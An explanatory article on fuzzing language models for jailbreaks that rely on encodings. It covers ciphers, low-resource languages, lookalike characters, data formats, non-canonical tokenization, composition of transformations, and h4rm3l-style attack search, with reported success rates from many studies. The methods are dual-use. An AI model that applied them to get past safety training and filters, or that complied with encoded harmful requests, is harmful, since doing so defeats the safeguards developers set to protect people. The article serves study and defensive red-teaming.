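# Fuzzing language models to find encoding-based jailbreaks: methods, coverage and evidence

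## What is fuzzing, and what would it mean to fuzz a language model?

Fuzzing is a method of testing software in which a program, the fuzzer, generates many inputs, runs the software on each one and checks for failures. Security engineers use it on almost any software that reads files or messages from untrusted sources, including browsers, image viewers, network services and operating systems. Researchers have also used it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look for inputs that make a model produce content its developer tried to block.

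One type of such input is a request rewritten in another encoding, meaning any form of the text (another script, a cipher, another language) from which a reader can recover the original. Software can generate thousands of these rewritings, so they seem well suited to fuzzing. It is less clear how well the rest of the method applies, because fuzzing was developed for programs that crash.

### The fuzzing loop

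Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" beyond the inputs the program expects. At least some of the tests, in other words, are ones the developer did not plan for. Most fuzzers produce them in a loop:

1. The fuzzer chooses a seed, an existing input that is usually valid. For an image viewer this might be a small picture file. Fuzzers normally hold a pool of seeds.
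2. It mutates the seed. It might flip a few bits, delete a block of bytes, or join the first half of one file to the second half of another.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input.
4. It consults the oracle, the procedure that decides whether the run revealed a failure. The simplest oracle asks only whether the program crashed or stopped responding.
5. It keeps the mutated input as a new seed or discards it, and starts again.

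Some fuzzers skip a step, as Radamsa does by never updating its pool. The fifth step matters most for what follows because the rule for keeping inputs determines whether a fuzzer can build on what it has found.

### Random, grammar-aware and coverage-guided fuzzing

A random fuzzer writes arbitrary bytes, or changes arbitrary bytes in a seed, without using any information about the program's input format. This takes almost no effort to set up, but most programs check their input before doing anything else with it, and random bytes seldom pass the check. The University of Wisconsin-Madison course chapter *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) divides a typical program into layers. The outermost layer checks the input's format, the next works out which operation the user wants, and the last carries it out. Random input mostly finds bugs in the outermost layer.

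Grammar-aware fuzzing reaches deeper into a program by building or changing inputs according to rules that describe which inputs are well formed. For a database, the rules might put a valid command first and a table name where one belongs, and leave only the values to chance. But somebody has to write the rules, and the fuzzer will test only inputs that the rules allow.

Coverage-guided fuzzing instead uses feedback from earlier runs to choose which inputs to mutate. Coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has executed. Before testing starts, the tester adds small counters to the program, a step called instrumentation, so that every run records which parts executed. If an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it for further mutation, even if it hasn't caused a failure. A single fuzzer can also use a grammar to make inputs and coverage to decide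 which ones to keep.

Manès and colleagues also sort fuzzers by how much they can observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internal logic to work out which input would take a different path, which is thorough but slow. Grey-box fuzzers, including most coverage-guided ones, use only partial information about the program's internals and run many more tests. The usual distinction for language models is cruder and depends only on whether the tester has access to the model's internals (white-box) or not (black-box).

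### From line noise to AFL and libFuzzer

The name "fuzzing" comes from Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. On a stormy night in 1988, Miller was working from home over a telephone line, and the storm kept inserting stray characters into his commands. Such noise was normal at the time, but he was surprised that it crashed basic tools such as text editors.

Miller made the problem a class project, which led to *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989). They fed streams of random characters, some of them 100,000 characters long, to 88 standard programs. On each of the six UNIX systems that they tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. They acknowledged that their measure of correctness was coarse, since any run that ended normally counted as a success, whatever the program had printed.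 When Miller's group repeated the exercise in 2020, they still found many bugs with the classic tools, and a good number were of the same types as before.

Later researchers added feedback. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski wrote while at Google and released in November 2013, made coverage guidance popular, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026). AFL counts jumps between blocks of code and keeps an input that causes a new jump or substantially changes the count for a known one. For example, it keeps an input that makes a block run twice instead of once, but not one that only makes a loop run 48 times instead of 47.

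AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the design document for the original AFL, compares blind fuzzing with fuzzing guided by AFL's full feedback. The target was GNU patch, which applies lists of changes to text files, and the seed was a dummy text file that exercised 156 blocks of code. Blind fuzzing raised this to 228 blocks, and its best input contained the first four bytes of a valid change list. With full feedback, the fuzzer reached 1,765 blocks and assembled a change list with four sections, although it had been given no description of the format. The gap is large, although the comparison covers only one program and one pass through the queue.

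LLVM's *libFuzzer* applies the same principle to single functions. The tester writes a short piece of code that passes an array of bytes to the function being tested, and libFuzzer calls this code repeatedly inside one process. Its original developers now work on a newer engine, Centipede, and fix only important bugs in libFuzzer.

In 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By July 2026, it had found tens of thousands of bugs, as Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing*. They also describe AI models that help write the code connecting a fuzzer to the software it tests. Fuzzing a language model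 means putting the model itself in the place of that software.

### A worked example: the date parser

The toy parser below shows how feedback helps a fuzzer. It reads a date such as 2024-01-15 and has three nested branches, the last of which contains a bug that crashes the parser when the date is 30 February.

```
def parse(date):
    if date[5:7] == "02":        # branch 1: the month is February
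        if date[8] == "3":       # branch 2: the day starts with 3
            if date[9] == "0":   # branch 3: the day is the 30th
                crash()
```

Suppose each mutation replaces one of the ten characters, chosen at random, with one of 100 possible characters. Any particular change then has a 1 in 1,000 chance (1/10 × 1/100). Turning the seed 2024-01-15 into 2024-02-30 takes three particular changes, one to the month and two to the day.

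A blind fuzzer that makes one change per test and always starts from the original seed will never find the bug. If it makes three changes per test instead, the right three can come in any of six orders, so its chance of finding the bug in each test is 6 × (1/1,000)³, about one in 167 million.

With coverage feedback, one change per test is enough. After about 1,000 tests, on average, the fuzzer produces 2024-02-15. This input doesn't cause a crash, but the fuzzer keeps it because it runs branch 1 for the first time. Mutating it produces 2024-02-35, which reaches branch 2, after about 1,000 more tests. Mutating that input produces 2024-02-30, which causes the crash, after about another 1,000. The total is about 3,000 tests, or 6,000 if the fuzzer divides its effort evenly among all the seeds it has kept. The waiting times add up because the fuzzer keeps the result of each step, whereas a blind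 fuzzer has to make all three unlikely changes in the same test, so their probabilities multiply.

This works only because the parser checks the date piece by piece. If it compared the whole string "02-30" in a single step, there would be no intermediate branch to record partial success, and the coverage feedback wouldn't help the fuzzer find the date.

A grammar would do even better here. A fuzzer that draws a month from 01 to 12 and a day from 01 to 31 has 372 possible combinations, so it needs about 372 tests on average. But its rules exclude month 13, so it would miss any bug there.

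Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, work through a similar toy example, a program that crashes only on the word "bad!". Random generation needs about four billion inputs on average to find the crash. Coverage feedback cuts this to about 256,000 if the fuzzer runs a fixed 65,536 tests on a seed each time it picks one, and to about 4,000 if it runs only a few on a new seed at first and gradually increases the number. They wanted to reduce wasted tests on real programs, where most mutated inputs follow the same few paths, often the ones that reject malformed files. After AFL had run for ten minutes on a small developer tool, 30% of the paths it had found had been tested only once, and another 10% had been tested between 1,000 and 100,000 times each.

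Feedback also doesn't guarantee success within a given number of inputs. *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, runs a version of the same program on 30,000 inputs, starting from the word "good". The blind fuzzer gets as far as the first letter, while the coverage-guided one reaches "bad4u", one comparison short of the crash.

### Language models and their safeguards

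A language model takes text as input and continues it. Tokenization first splits the text into numbered units called tokens, which the model processes instead of letters. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word or a word in an unfamiliar script may take several. Two strings that look alike to a person can therefore reach the model as quite different sequences. To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it usually draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

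Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, after which it will continue almost any text it is given. They then give it safety training, which uses examples and ratings of good and bad answers to make it decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. This training adjusts the same network that the model uses for every other task. It makes the model tend to refuse such requests, but it doesn't create an explicit rule that a tester could look up.

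Many deployed systems add filters, which are software separate from the model. An input filter checks the request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Some filters check the text against a list of words, and others are trained models. "Safeguard" is the general word for both filters and safety training.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the oracle records a jailbreak. If a tester tries 200 forbidden requests and the oracle records 30 jailbreaks, the ASR is 15%. Some publications report ASR@N, which counts a request as a success if any of N attempts works. The ASR for the same model may well be 15% with one attempt per request and far higher with 100, so a rate without its N is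 hard to interpret. The rate also depends on which requests the tester chose and how strict the oracle was.

### Where the match holds and where it fails

Most of the loop has an obvious counterpart.

| Part of the loop | Testing a program | Testing a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A valid file or command | A request, or the wording around one |
| Mutation | Flipping bits, inserting or deleting bytes | Rephrasing, translating, changing the encoding |
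| Run | Execute the program | Send the text to the model and its filters, collect the answer |
| Oracle | Did it crash or hang? | Did the answer contain what the safeguards should block? |
| Keep or discard | Keep the input if new code ran | No agreed equivalent |

Mutation is already harder than the table suggests. A picture file with flipped bits is a valid test whatever it now depicts, but a mutated request must keep its original meaning. If it doesn't, a harmless answer provides no evidence about the safeguards.

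The oracle is a bigger problem. A model that produces forbidden content does not crash. It returns fluent text and finishes normally, which would count as a success under Miller's oracle. The University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter gives the example of a compiler that prints the Gettysburg Address in Latin, which passes because it has not crashed. For a language model, every failure of interest is of this kind. The definition of fuzz testing can still cover these failures, since Manès and colleagues allow any security policy whose violation is observable in a run, but a person or a program has to read the answer and decide whether it violates the policy. Usually this judge is another language model, which makes mistakes of its own.

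Randomness also makes language models harder to fuzz. LLVM instructs its users that code under test "must be as deterministic as possible", because random behaviour makes fuzzing inefficient, and AFL runs each newly kept seed several times to check that the same input takes the same path. A language model that samples its answers doesn't meet this condition, and may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards hold, and a failure found once may not recur when the prompt is repeated. Testers can often make the software pick the most probable token every time, which removes most of the variation, but the system they test then behaves differently from the one the public uses.

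A language model has no set of branches to count. Its software performs much the same sequence of multiplications on different numbers for every prompt, whether the model refuses or complies, so a first test of "What is the capital of France?" would cover nearly all the code. Researchers have proposed substitutes that use the numbers instead, such as neuron coverage, which records the units of the network that a set of tests activates. A black-box tester cannot use these measures because the numbers are hidden. From the outside, a refusal often looks the same whether the attempt came close or missed entirely, so the tester often gets no sign of partial progress, just as the date-parser fuzzer would get none if the program compared "02-30" in one step.

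These problems are worse because language-model queries cost money, whereas software fuzzers can run many unproductive tests because each one is nearly free. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, the 6,000 guided tests of the date parser would cost $6, the 167 million blind ones would cost $167,000, and the daily volume that Chang and colleagues reported for OSS-Fuzz would cost $10 billion. A judge model adds to the cost of every test, and repeating each prompt to average out the randomness multiplies it. A language-model fuzzer therefore has to choose its inputs far more carefully than AFL does, without the coverage signal that guides most of AFL's choices.

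## Why can a change of encoding get a request past safeguards?

A model can answer an encoded request only if it can read the encoding. For example, one simple cipher replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so "capital of France" becomes "dbqjubm pg Gsbodf". Developers don't need to teach a model this cipher, because websites about puzzles and programming explain it. If pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, included enough of these pages, the model may well answer "Paris". Whether it would refuse a harmful request in the same cipher depends on its safety training, which uses far less text, probably with very little of it in cipher.

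### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this problem mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more forms of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. If a request is in a form that the model can read but that is unlike any of the safety examples, the model tends to answer it as it would any other request.

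Wei and colleagues also identify a second cause, competing objectives. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how developers train a model to respond helpfully before they train it to refuse. These two aims can conflict. For example, a prompt might set rules for the answer's wording that make it hard to refuse, so the model has to break either those rules or its safety training. When Wei and colleagues changed two such prompts so that they no longer discouraged refusal, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from about a quarter to 6% or less.

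Training on safety examples in more encodings could fix mismatched generalization, at least for those encodings. But Wei and colleagues argued that more data would not remove competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) restates both causes in terms of the language domains that each training stage covered.

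Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, OpenAI's GPT-4 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests and labelled the answers by hand. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with one request and Claude with none. When the requests were in a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude with 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, but 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not follow the encoding, so its low rate does not show that it was better protected. The weakness appeared only in models that could read the encoded text. This fits mismatched generalization well, though the evidence is indirect because the developers had not published their training data and outsiders could not check what the safety examples covered.

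### Character substitutions and ciphers

Some encodings swap letters for similar-looking ones and stay readable to a person, while others replace or rearrange letters by a rule and have to be decoded. Either way, the model receives unfamiliar tokens, and how much it understands depends largely on how often the encoding occurred in its pretraining text. A filter that searches for listed words may find none of them. A filter that is itself a model can also miss the request, especially if it is less capable than the model it protects and can't decode the text.

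*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, August 2023) was an early study of ciphers. The researchers sent 199 requests in each of 11 categories, such as crime and insults, to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in English and Chinese. They included instructions and sample exchanges with each encoded request, and used GPT-4 to judge the decoded answers. With the most effective English cipher, 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 72.1% of GPT-4's were unsafe. The Chinese figures were 17.4% and 45.2%.

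GPT-4, the stronger model, did worse on safety than GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could read more of the ciphers. In a manual check of the crime category, GPT-4 gave at least some sensible answers in all four English ciphers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in only one. Yuan and colleagues also created ciphers by substituting characters at random, which could not have appeared in pretraining data. These ciphers failed even with ten or more examples.

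Much of the cipher study's main result came from the text around the cipher. In a control that kept similar surrounding text but left the request in ordinary language, 70.9% of GPT-4's English answers in the crime category were unsafe, close to the 55% to 73% for real ciphers. When harmless sample exchanges replaced the harmful ones, the rates for real ciphers fell to between 2% and 40%. The effect of the surrounding text looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalization.

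In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful requests and harmless ones on matching topics. They sent each request in three forms: as plain text, as plain text inside the usual attack template, and encoded inside the template. With lookalike characters, the models refused 91% to 99% of the harmful requests, which would count as a success in a conventional test. But they also refused 30% to 99% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% to 16% in plain text. One model refused 99% of both. The template caused this loss of discrimination between harmful and harmless requests in two models, and the lookalike characters caused it in a third.

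In a second encoding, one model refused 44% of harmful requests, down from 95% in plain text, and only 6% of harmless ones. That is what mismatched generalization would look like, because the model could still read and answer encoded requests but refused far fewer of the harmful ones. The same model had refused 93% of harmful requests in lookalike characters, so "encoded text" is too broad a category to predict what a model will do.

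In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), three simple obfuscations succeeded only 1.3% of the time on average across five older open models. This low rate could mean that the safeguards held or that the models couldn't read the requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the models tested could decode one common cipher, which made that attack useless against them.

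### Other scripts and low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text in a model's training data. Researchers often estimate this from the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and count a language as low-resource if its share is below 0.1%. A large model may still read such a language reasonably well. Writing a language in a different script, such as Russian in Latin letters, also gives the model unfamiliar tokens for words it may know.

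There is little safety data for these languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found no material originally written in Hausa or Swahili on self-harm or sexual content. French material on these subjects was also sparse and relied on translation, so part of the gap seems to come from neglect of the subjects.

Two studies from October 2023 measured the effect. In one of them, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and labelled the answers by hand. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, but 79% succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages. The best single language reached 53%. In two of the four, about two thirds of the replies were unclear, so GPT-4's grasp of the language limited the attack.

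In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 requests from English into nine languages. GPT-4's rate of unsafe responses was 1% in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. When a request counted as successful if it worked in any of three low-resource languages, the rate was 23%, far below the 79% that Yong and colleagues reported. The two studies used different requests, translations and judges, so neither figure is a general rate for GPT-4.

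Deng and colleagues then added a known jailbreak prompt in English. GPT-4's average unsafe rate across the nine languages rose from 6% to 41%, and the choice of language mattered much less. They suggested that the added instructions mostly determined the outcome, which would make this a case of competing objectives. Further training on safety examples in several languages lowered ChatGPT's unsafe rate by about 6 percentage points without the jailbreak prompt and 21 with it, but also made it somewhat less useful.

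The language gap has persisted in smaller open models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3% in one model and from 85.6% to 28.8% in another. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they were still answering selectively. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that safety training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

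### Data formats

A request or an answer can also be written as program code or structured data such as JSON. Models read these formats easily because pretraining includes a great deal of code. The safeguard may then fail on the answer as well as on the request. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026), safety training usually teaches models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary sentences. Some software forces every token a model produces to fit a formal grammar, such as that of a programming language. The model may then be unable to write an ordinary refusal, and it may not have been trained to refuse within the grammar.

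Both causes contribute to this failure, because the forced format competes with the refusal and safety training covered too few ways to refuse. Combining transformations can make the causes even harder to separate, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses such combinations to test mismatched generalization.

### Unusual tokenizations of unchanged text

The last family leaves every character unchanged and alters only how the text splits into tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of one model's tokenizer, which always splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also allows "peng" and "uin". The standard split is called canonical, and models normally train only on that one. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

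Geh and colleagues tested how much meaning survives unusual token splits by giving three open models 15 multiple-choice questions and sampling 128 splits at each distance from the canonical one. Accuracy declined gradually as the splits became more unusual. The models still understood moderately unusual splits, but their safety training was less effective on them. Geh and colleagues also searched for splits that made a compliant answer more likely, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully they met the harmful request. On one standard set of requests, the average score rose from about 0.02 with canonical splits to between 0.15 and 0.28, depending on the model.

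Their explanation is mismatched generalization at the level of tokens. Pretraining uses so much data that the model learns to understand many possible tokenizations of a text, even though it has seen only the canonical one. Post-training, which includes safety training, uses much less data, so its effect may stay close to the canonical tokenization. If so, a full fix might require building safety into pretraining. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not test whether more safety training would close the gap.

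*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the amount of data is the whole explanation. On 20 benchmarks of harmless tasks, three models kept between 73% and 93% of their usual performance when the text was split into tokens at random, and the stronger models kept more. Models that had only been pretrained seemed to understand the questions but replied in misspelled nonsense. Fluent answers appeared with instruction tuning, which is part of post-training. If a comparatively small stage of training can teach a model to answer tokenizations it has never seen, the size of the stage can't by itself explain why refusals would carry over less well.

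*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the effect also varies by language. Its practical reach is limited because an attacker has to submit tokens directly, which many commercial services don't allow, and because retokenizing the input removes most of the problem.

### Missing the harm or failing to act on it

Mismatched generalization describes training and behaviour but does not specify what happens inside the model. The model might fail to detect that an encoded request is harmful, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway.

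Aziz and colleagues found mostly the second. They measured the models' internal activity on prompts in ten high-resource languages and calculated the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. This difference defines a direction, and a prompt's position along it serves as a harmfulness score. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in one model and cut the refusal rate to below 15% in the other two, so the direction helps cause refusals.

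In low-resource languages, harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful prompts in high-resource languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses any request scoring above 5. A harmful request might score 7 in English and 4 in Khmer, while a harmless one scores 2 in English and 1 in Khmer. The harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in both languages, but the model refuses it only in English. Artificially adding the direction restored many refusals, but not all.

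*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's representation of harm in English. The two findings may be compatible, since a weak connection could produce a lower score. But Aziz and colleagues provide better evidence about cause, because they changed the models' internal activity and observed the effect, while the 2026 result is correlational.

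In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined whether two open filter models read the encoded content they fail to block, using 19 encoding conditions. At first, one filter seemed to represent the content of a cipher while blocking none of it, but they discarded this result because the filter's underlying model could not decode that cipher. After further checks, including one for prompt length, they could draw conclusions about at most four conditions per filter. The clearest case was one encoding, where the filters let through 8 and 7 of 100 harmful prompts although their internal activity revealed the content. For true ciphers, the method could not establish whether the filters had read anything.

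### What would count against the account?

If mismatched generalization explains these jailbreaks, an encoding that the model can't read should not work. The 2023 results are consistent with this, but the test is weak because a model can hardly answer a request it can't read.

Wei and colleagues also expected each new, stronger generation of models to read more encodings, and so to have more gaps unless safety training kept up. The first part of that prediction has held. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. But the study measured accuracy on science questions and how much of it the models lost under a jailbreak (the "jailbreak tax"), so it gives little evidence of how often stronger models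 refuse.

Developers can evidently close particular gaps. A newer version of GPT-4 complied with only 0.2% of requests when Yong and colleagues tried the standard encoding that had worked on about a third of the earlier requests. Yong and colleagues used different requests, and could only guess that OpenAI had added a specific safeguard. Such a fix is compatible with mismatched generalization, which predicts failures only on inputs that safety training hasn't covered.

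There is some evidence that safety training carries over to forms it never covered, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a filter trained on sets of 2 to 12 languages and tested on 20. It did about as well on languages absent from its training as on those included, and most of the benefit came from moving from two training languages to four. In their work on harmless encoded requests, Zhang and colleagues also tracked one model throughout post-training. The difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text, and from 20 to 46 in encoded text. Safety improved by about the same amount in both, so it was still weaker in encoded text at the end.

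Mismatched generalization is consistent with either result because it doesn't specify how far safety training should spread. A sharper test would use an encoding known to be absent from the safety data. Testers would first confirm that a series of increasingly capable models could read harmless text in that encoding. They would then compare how often the models refused harmful and harmless requests in the encoding and in plain text, using the template alone as a control. If the gap between the encoding and plain text shrank as the models improved, the prediction for stronger models would be wrong.

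*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) reports that models that reason in writing before they answer often decode a harmful request, recognize it as harmful, begin to comply and then correct themselves, although the final answer may still contain problematic material. A plausible explanation is that writing the request out in plain language returns it to the form that the model's safety training covered best.

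## How can a grammar describe the space of encodings?

A request can go through several encodings in turn, so there are soon too many combinations to list. A grammar describes these combinations in a few rules. It has a start symbol and, for each symbol, a rule listing what may replace it. Software begins with the start symbol and keeps making replacements until no symbols are left.

An example in The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Grammars* describes American phone numbers in seven rules. The area code and the next three digits each start with a digit from 2 to 9, so each can take 800 values, and the last four digits can take 10,000. The rules describe 800 × 800 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion numbers. All of them have the right format, and the tester knows how many there are before running any tests.

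A grammar for encodings can work the same way, except that it generates sequences of steps for software to carry out. This toy version has two harmless words and three steps:

```
<test> ::= <word> | shift(<test>) | reverse(<test>) | rotate(<test>)
<word> ::= garden | pencil
```

"Shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, "reverse" writes the word backwards, and "rotate" moves the first letter to the end. The first rule is recursive, meaning that `<test>` can appear in its own replacement, so the grammar allows any number of steps. With a limit of three steps, it describes 2 + 6 + 18 + 54 = 80 tests.

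### Invertible transformations and composition

A transformation f is invertible if some function f⁻¹ undoes it for every text s:

f⁻¹(f(s)) = s

All three toy steps are invertible, but deleting the vowels is not. It turns both "planet" and "plant" into "plnt", and no function could recover the original word from that.

Composition means applying one transformation to the result of another. If g(s) = f₂(f₁(s)), then undoing g means undoing the last step first: g⁻¹(t) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(t)). Take "garden", with "reverse" as f₁ and "shift" as f₂:

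1. Reversing gives "nedrag".
2. Shifting gives "ofesbh".
3. Shifting back gives "nedrag".
4. Reversing again gives "garden".

Any chain of invertible steps is invertible, so a tester who has written an encoder and a decoder for each step does not need to write a separate decoder for each chain.

An invertible change keeps all the information needed to recover the original request, which solves one of the problems with mutating requests. If the model replies in the same encoding, software can also decode the reply before a judge reads it.

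In practice, testers relax the definition slightly to include encodings that lose the difference between capital and lowercase letters, since that loss rarely matters. Translation fits the definition only loosely, because translating a sentence into another language and back often changes its wording.

### How large is the space?

With 20 transformations and no repeats, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples. Adding the 20 single transformations gives 7,240 sequences of up to three steps. Trying each sequence on 320 requests would take about 2.3 million prompts, and a judge would have to assess them all. Allowing a fourth step would add another 116,280 sequences.

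These figures count sequences, and different sequences can produce the same text. Shifting and reversing "garden" gives "ofesbh" in either order. The order matters for other pairs of operations. Reversing "garden" and then rotating it gives "edragn", while rotating and then reversing gives "gnedra".

A test can have far fewer distinct inputs than planned. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) applied harmless distortions, such as blur and typing errors, to images and to questions about them. The design specified 661,500 inputs per model, but only 384,069 were distinct, partly because some distortions left a short question unchanged. Testers should therefore remove duplicates before reporting the size of a space.

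Some rules also have settings, which can make the space far larger. A cipher that replaces each letter with another according to a fixed key is one rule with about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) cites earlier work on similar random mappings and concludes that there are too many for a filter to cover one by one.

### The string-composition study

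*Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, November 2024) built a test generator on invertible transformations. The study used 20 transformations and the 320 test requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It tested three models from Anthropic's Claude family and two from OpenAI's GPT-4o family. One of these models, GPT-4o-mini, also judged all the answers.

Huang first tried each transformation alone, and many had unimpressive success rates. Huang then calculated an ensemble rate, the share of requests on which at least one of the 20 transformations worked. On every model, the ensemble rate was well above that of the best single transformation.

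Next, Huang drew compositions at random. A few ordering rules excluded sequences that made no sense, leaving thousands of pairs and triples. One random composition per request had a low success rate. With 25 per request, the ASR was between 83.8% and 91.2%, depending on the model, though much of that comes from the number of attempts. The ensemble's rate was similar, so a random composition seems to have been about as effective, on average, as a single transformation.

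Each prompt also contained instructions and harmless sample exchanges that taught the model the encoding. Huang did not report a control with similar instructions and an unencoded request. When Yuan and colleagues ran such a control on GPT-4, the surrounding text accounted for much of the effect, so the encodings may not account for all of the effect in Huang's tests either.

### What the ensemble result means for defenders

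An ensemble always does at least as well as its best member, so the informative part of Huang's result is how much better it does. In a made-up example with ten requests, encoding A works on requests 1 to 4, B on 3 to 6, and C on 6 to 8. No single encoding works on more than four requests, but the ensemble works on eight. A defender who blocks A completely only reduces the ensemble from eight to six, because B still works on requests 3 and 4. If B and C worked only on requests that A also broke, the ensemble would do no better than A.

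Huang concluded that different transformations expose different weaknesses, and warned that defenders might need a separate fix for each one. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow just because many encodings together succeed more often than any one alone. If 20 encodings all exploited the same weakness and each had an independent 10% chance of success on any request, at least one would work on about 88% of requests. Huang always used the models' most probable output, which removes the randomness of sampling, but small differences in wording could still decide which attempts succeed.

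*Blind, Not Weak*, a later study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), provides more direct evidence. They tested 11 encoding attacks on two open models that accept both text and images. With the best single filter, at least one attack succeeded on 66% of requests for one model and 82% for the other, although the average attack succeeded on only 17% to 20%. When they added a step that decoded requests before filtering, one particular attack was the only one that succeeded on 18% to 27% of requests, depending on the filter. The filters' decisions suggest that this happened because decoding helped with some attacks but removed the signal that a filter needed to detect others.

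The average success rate per encoding is therefore a poor guide to how exposed a system is. A fix may reduce the targeted encoding's success rate to zero but barely change the ensemble rate, so testers should rerun the whole set of encodings after each fix.

### h4rm3l: attacks as programs

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) takes composition further with a small programming language for jailbreaks. A program in this language is a chain of primitives, each of which takes a text and returns a changed one. Some primitives encode or translate a request, while others rephrase it or place fixed text around it. The primitives don't have to be invertible, so the language covers many jailbreaks that are not encodings.

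Writing attacks as programs lets software search for new ones. In h4rm3l, a language model generates new programs from existing examples. The software tests each valid program on a few harmful requests and adds the programs that score above the average to the pool of examples. This is close to the fuzzing loop, with the success rate determining which inputs to keep.

The search produced 15,891 new programs aimed at six models, and 2,656 of them had an estimated ASR of at least 40%. These estimates are rough, because each came from only five requests. A program whose true rate was 20% would reach the 40% mark by luck about 26% of the time, by succeeding on two or more of the five. The judge added further error, since its verdicts matched the human consensus on 78% of answers, compared with 93% for individual people.

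Doumbouya and colleagues then tested the best programs on 50 requests. The highest success rate was 94% on GPT-4o and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet. These figures are not comparable because Anthropic had noticed the harmful output and added filters to the researchers' account before this test.

Success generally rose with the number of primitives in a program. This seems to conflict with Huang's finding that random compositions did about as well as single transformations, but h4rm3l kept building on programs that had worked. Its extra primitives could also be something other than encodings, so they didn't necessarily make a request harder to read, as each added layer of encoding does. Longer programs may also have appeared later in the search, when the examples were better, so length itself may explain only part of the trend.

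Programs that worked best on one model were rarely as effective on the others, although the best programs for every target also worked well on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Passing results from one model may therefore be weak evidence of how another would perform on the same tests.

Human testers also combine methods. Zhu and colleagues studied Claude models using 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Some jailbreaks used a single mechanism and others combined several, and software could apply each one to a new request without a language model.

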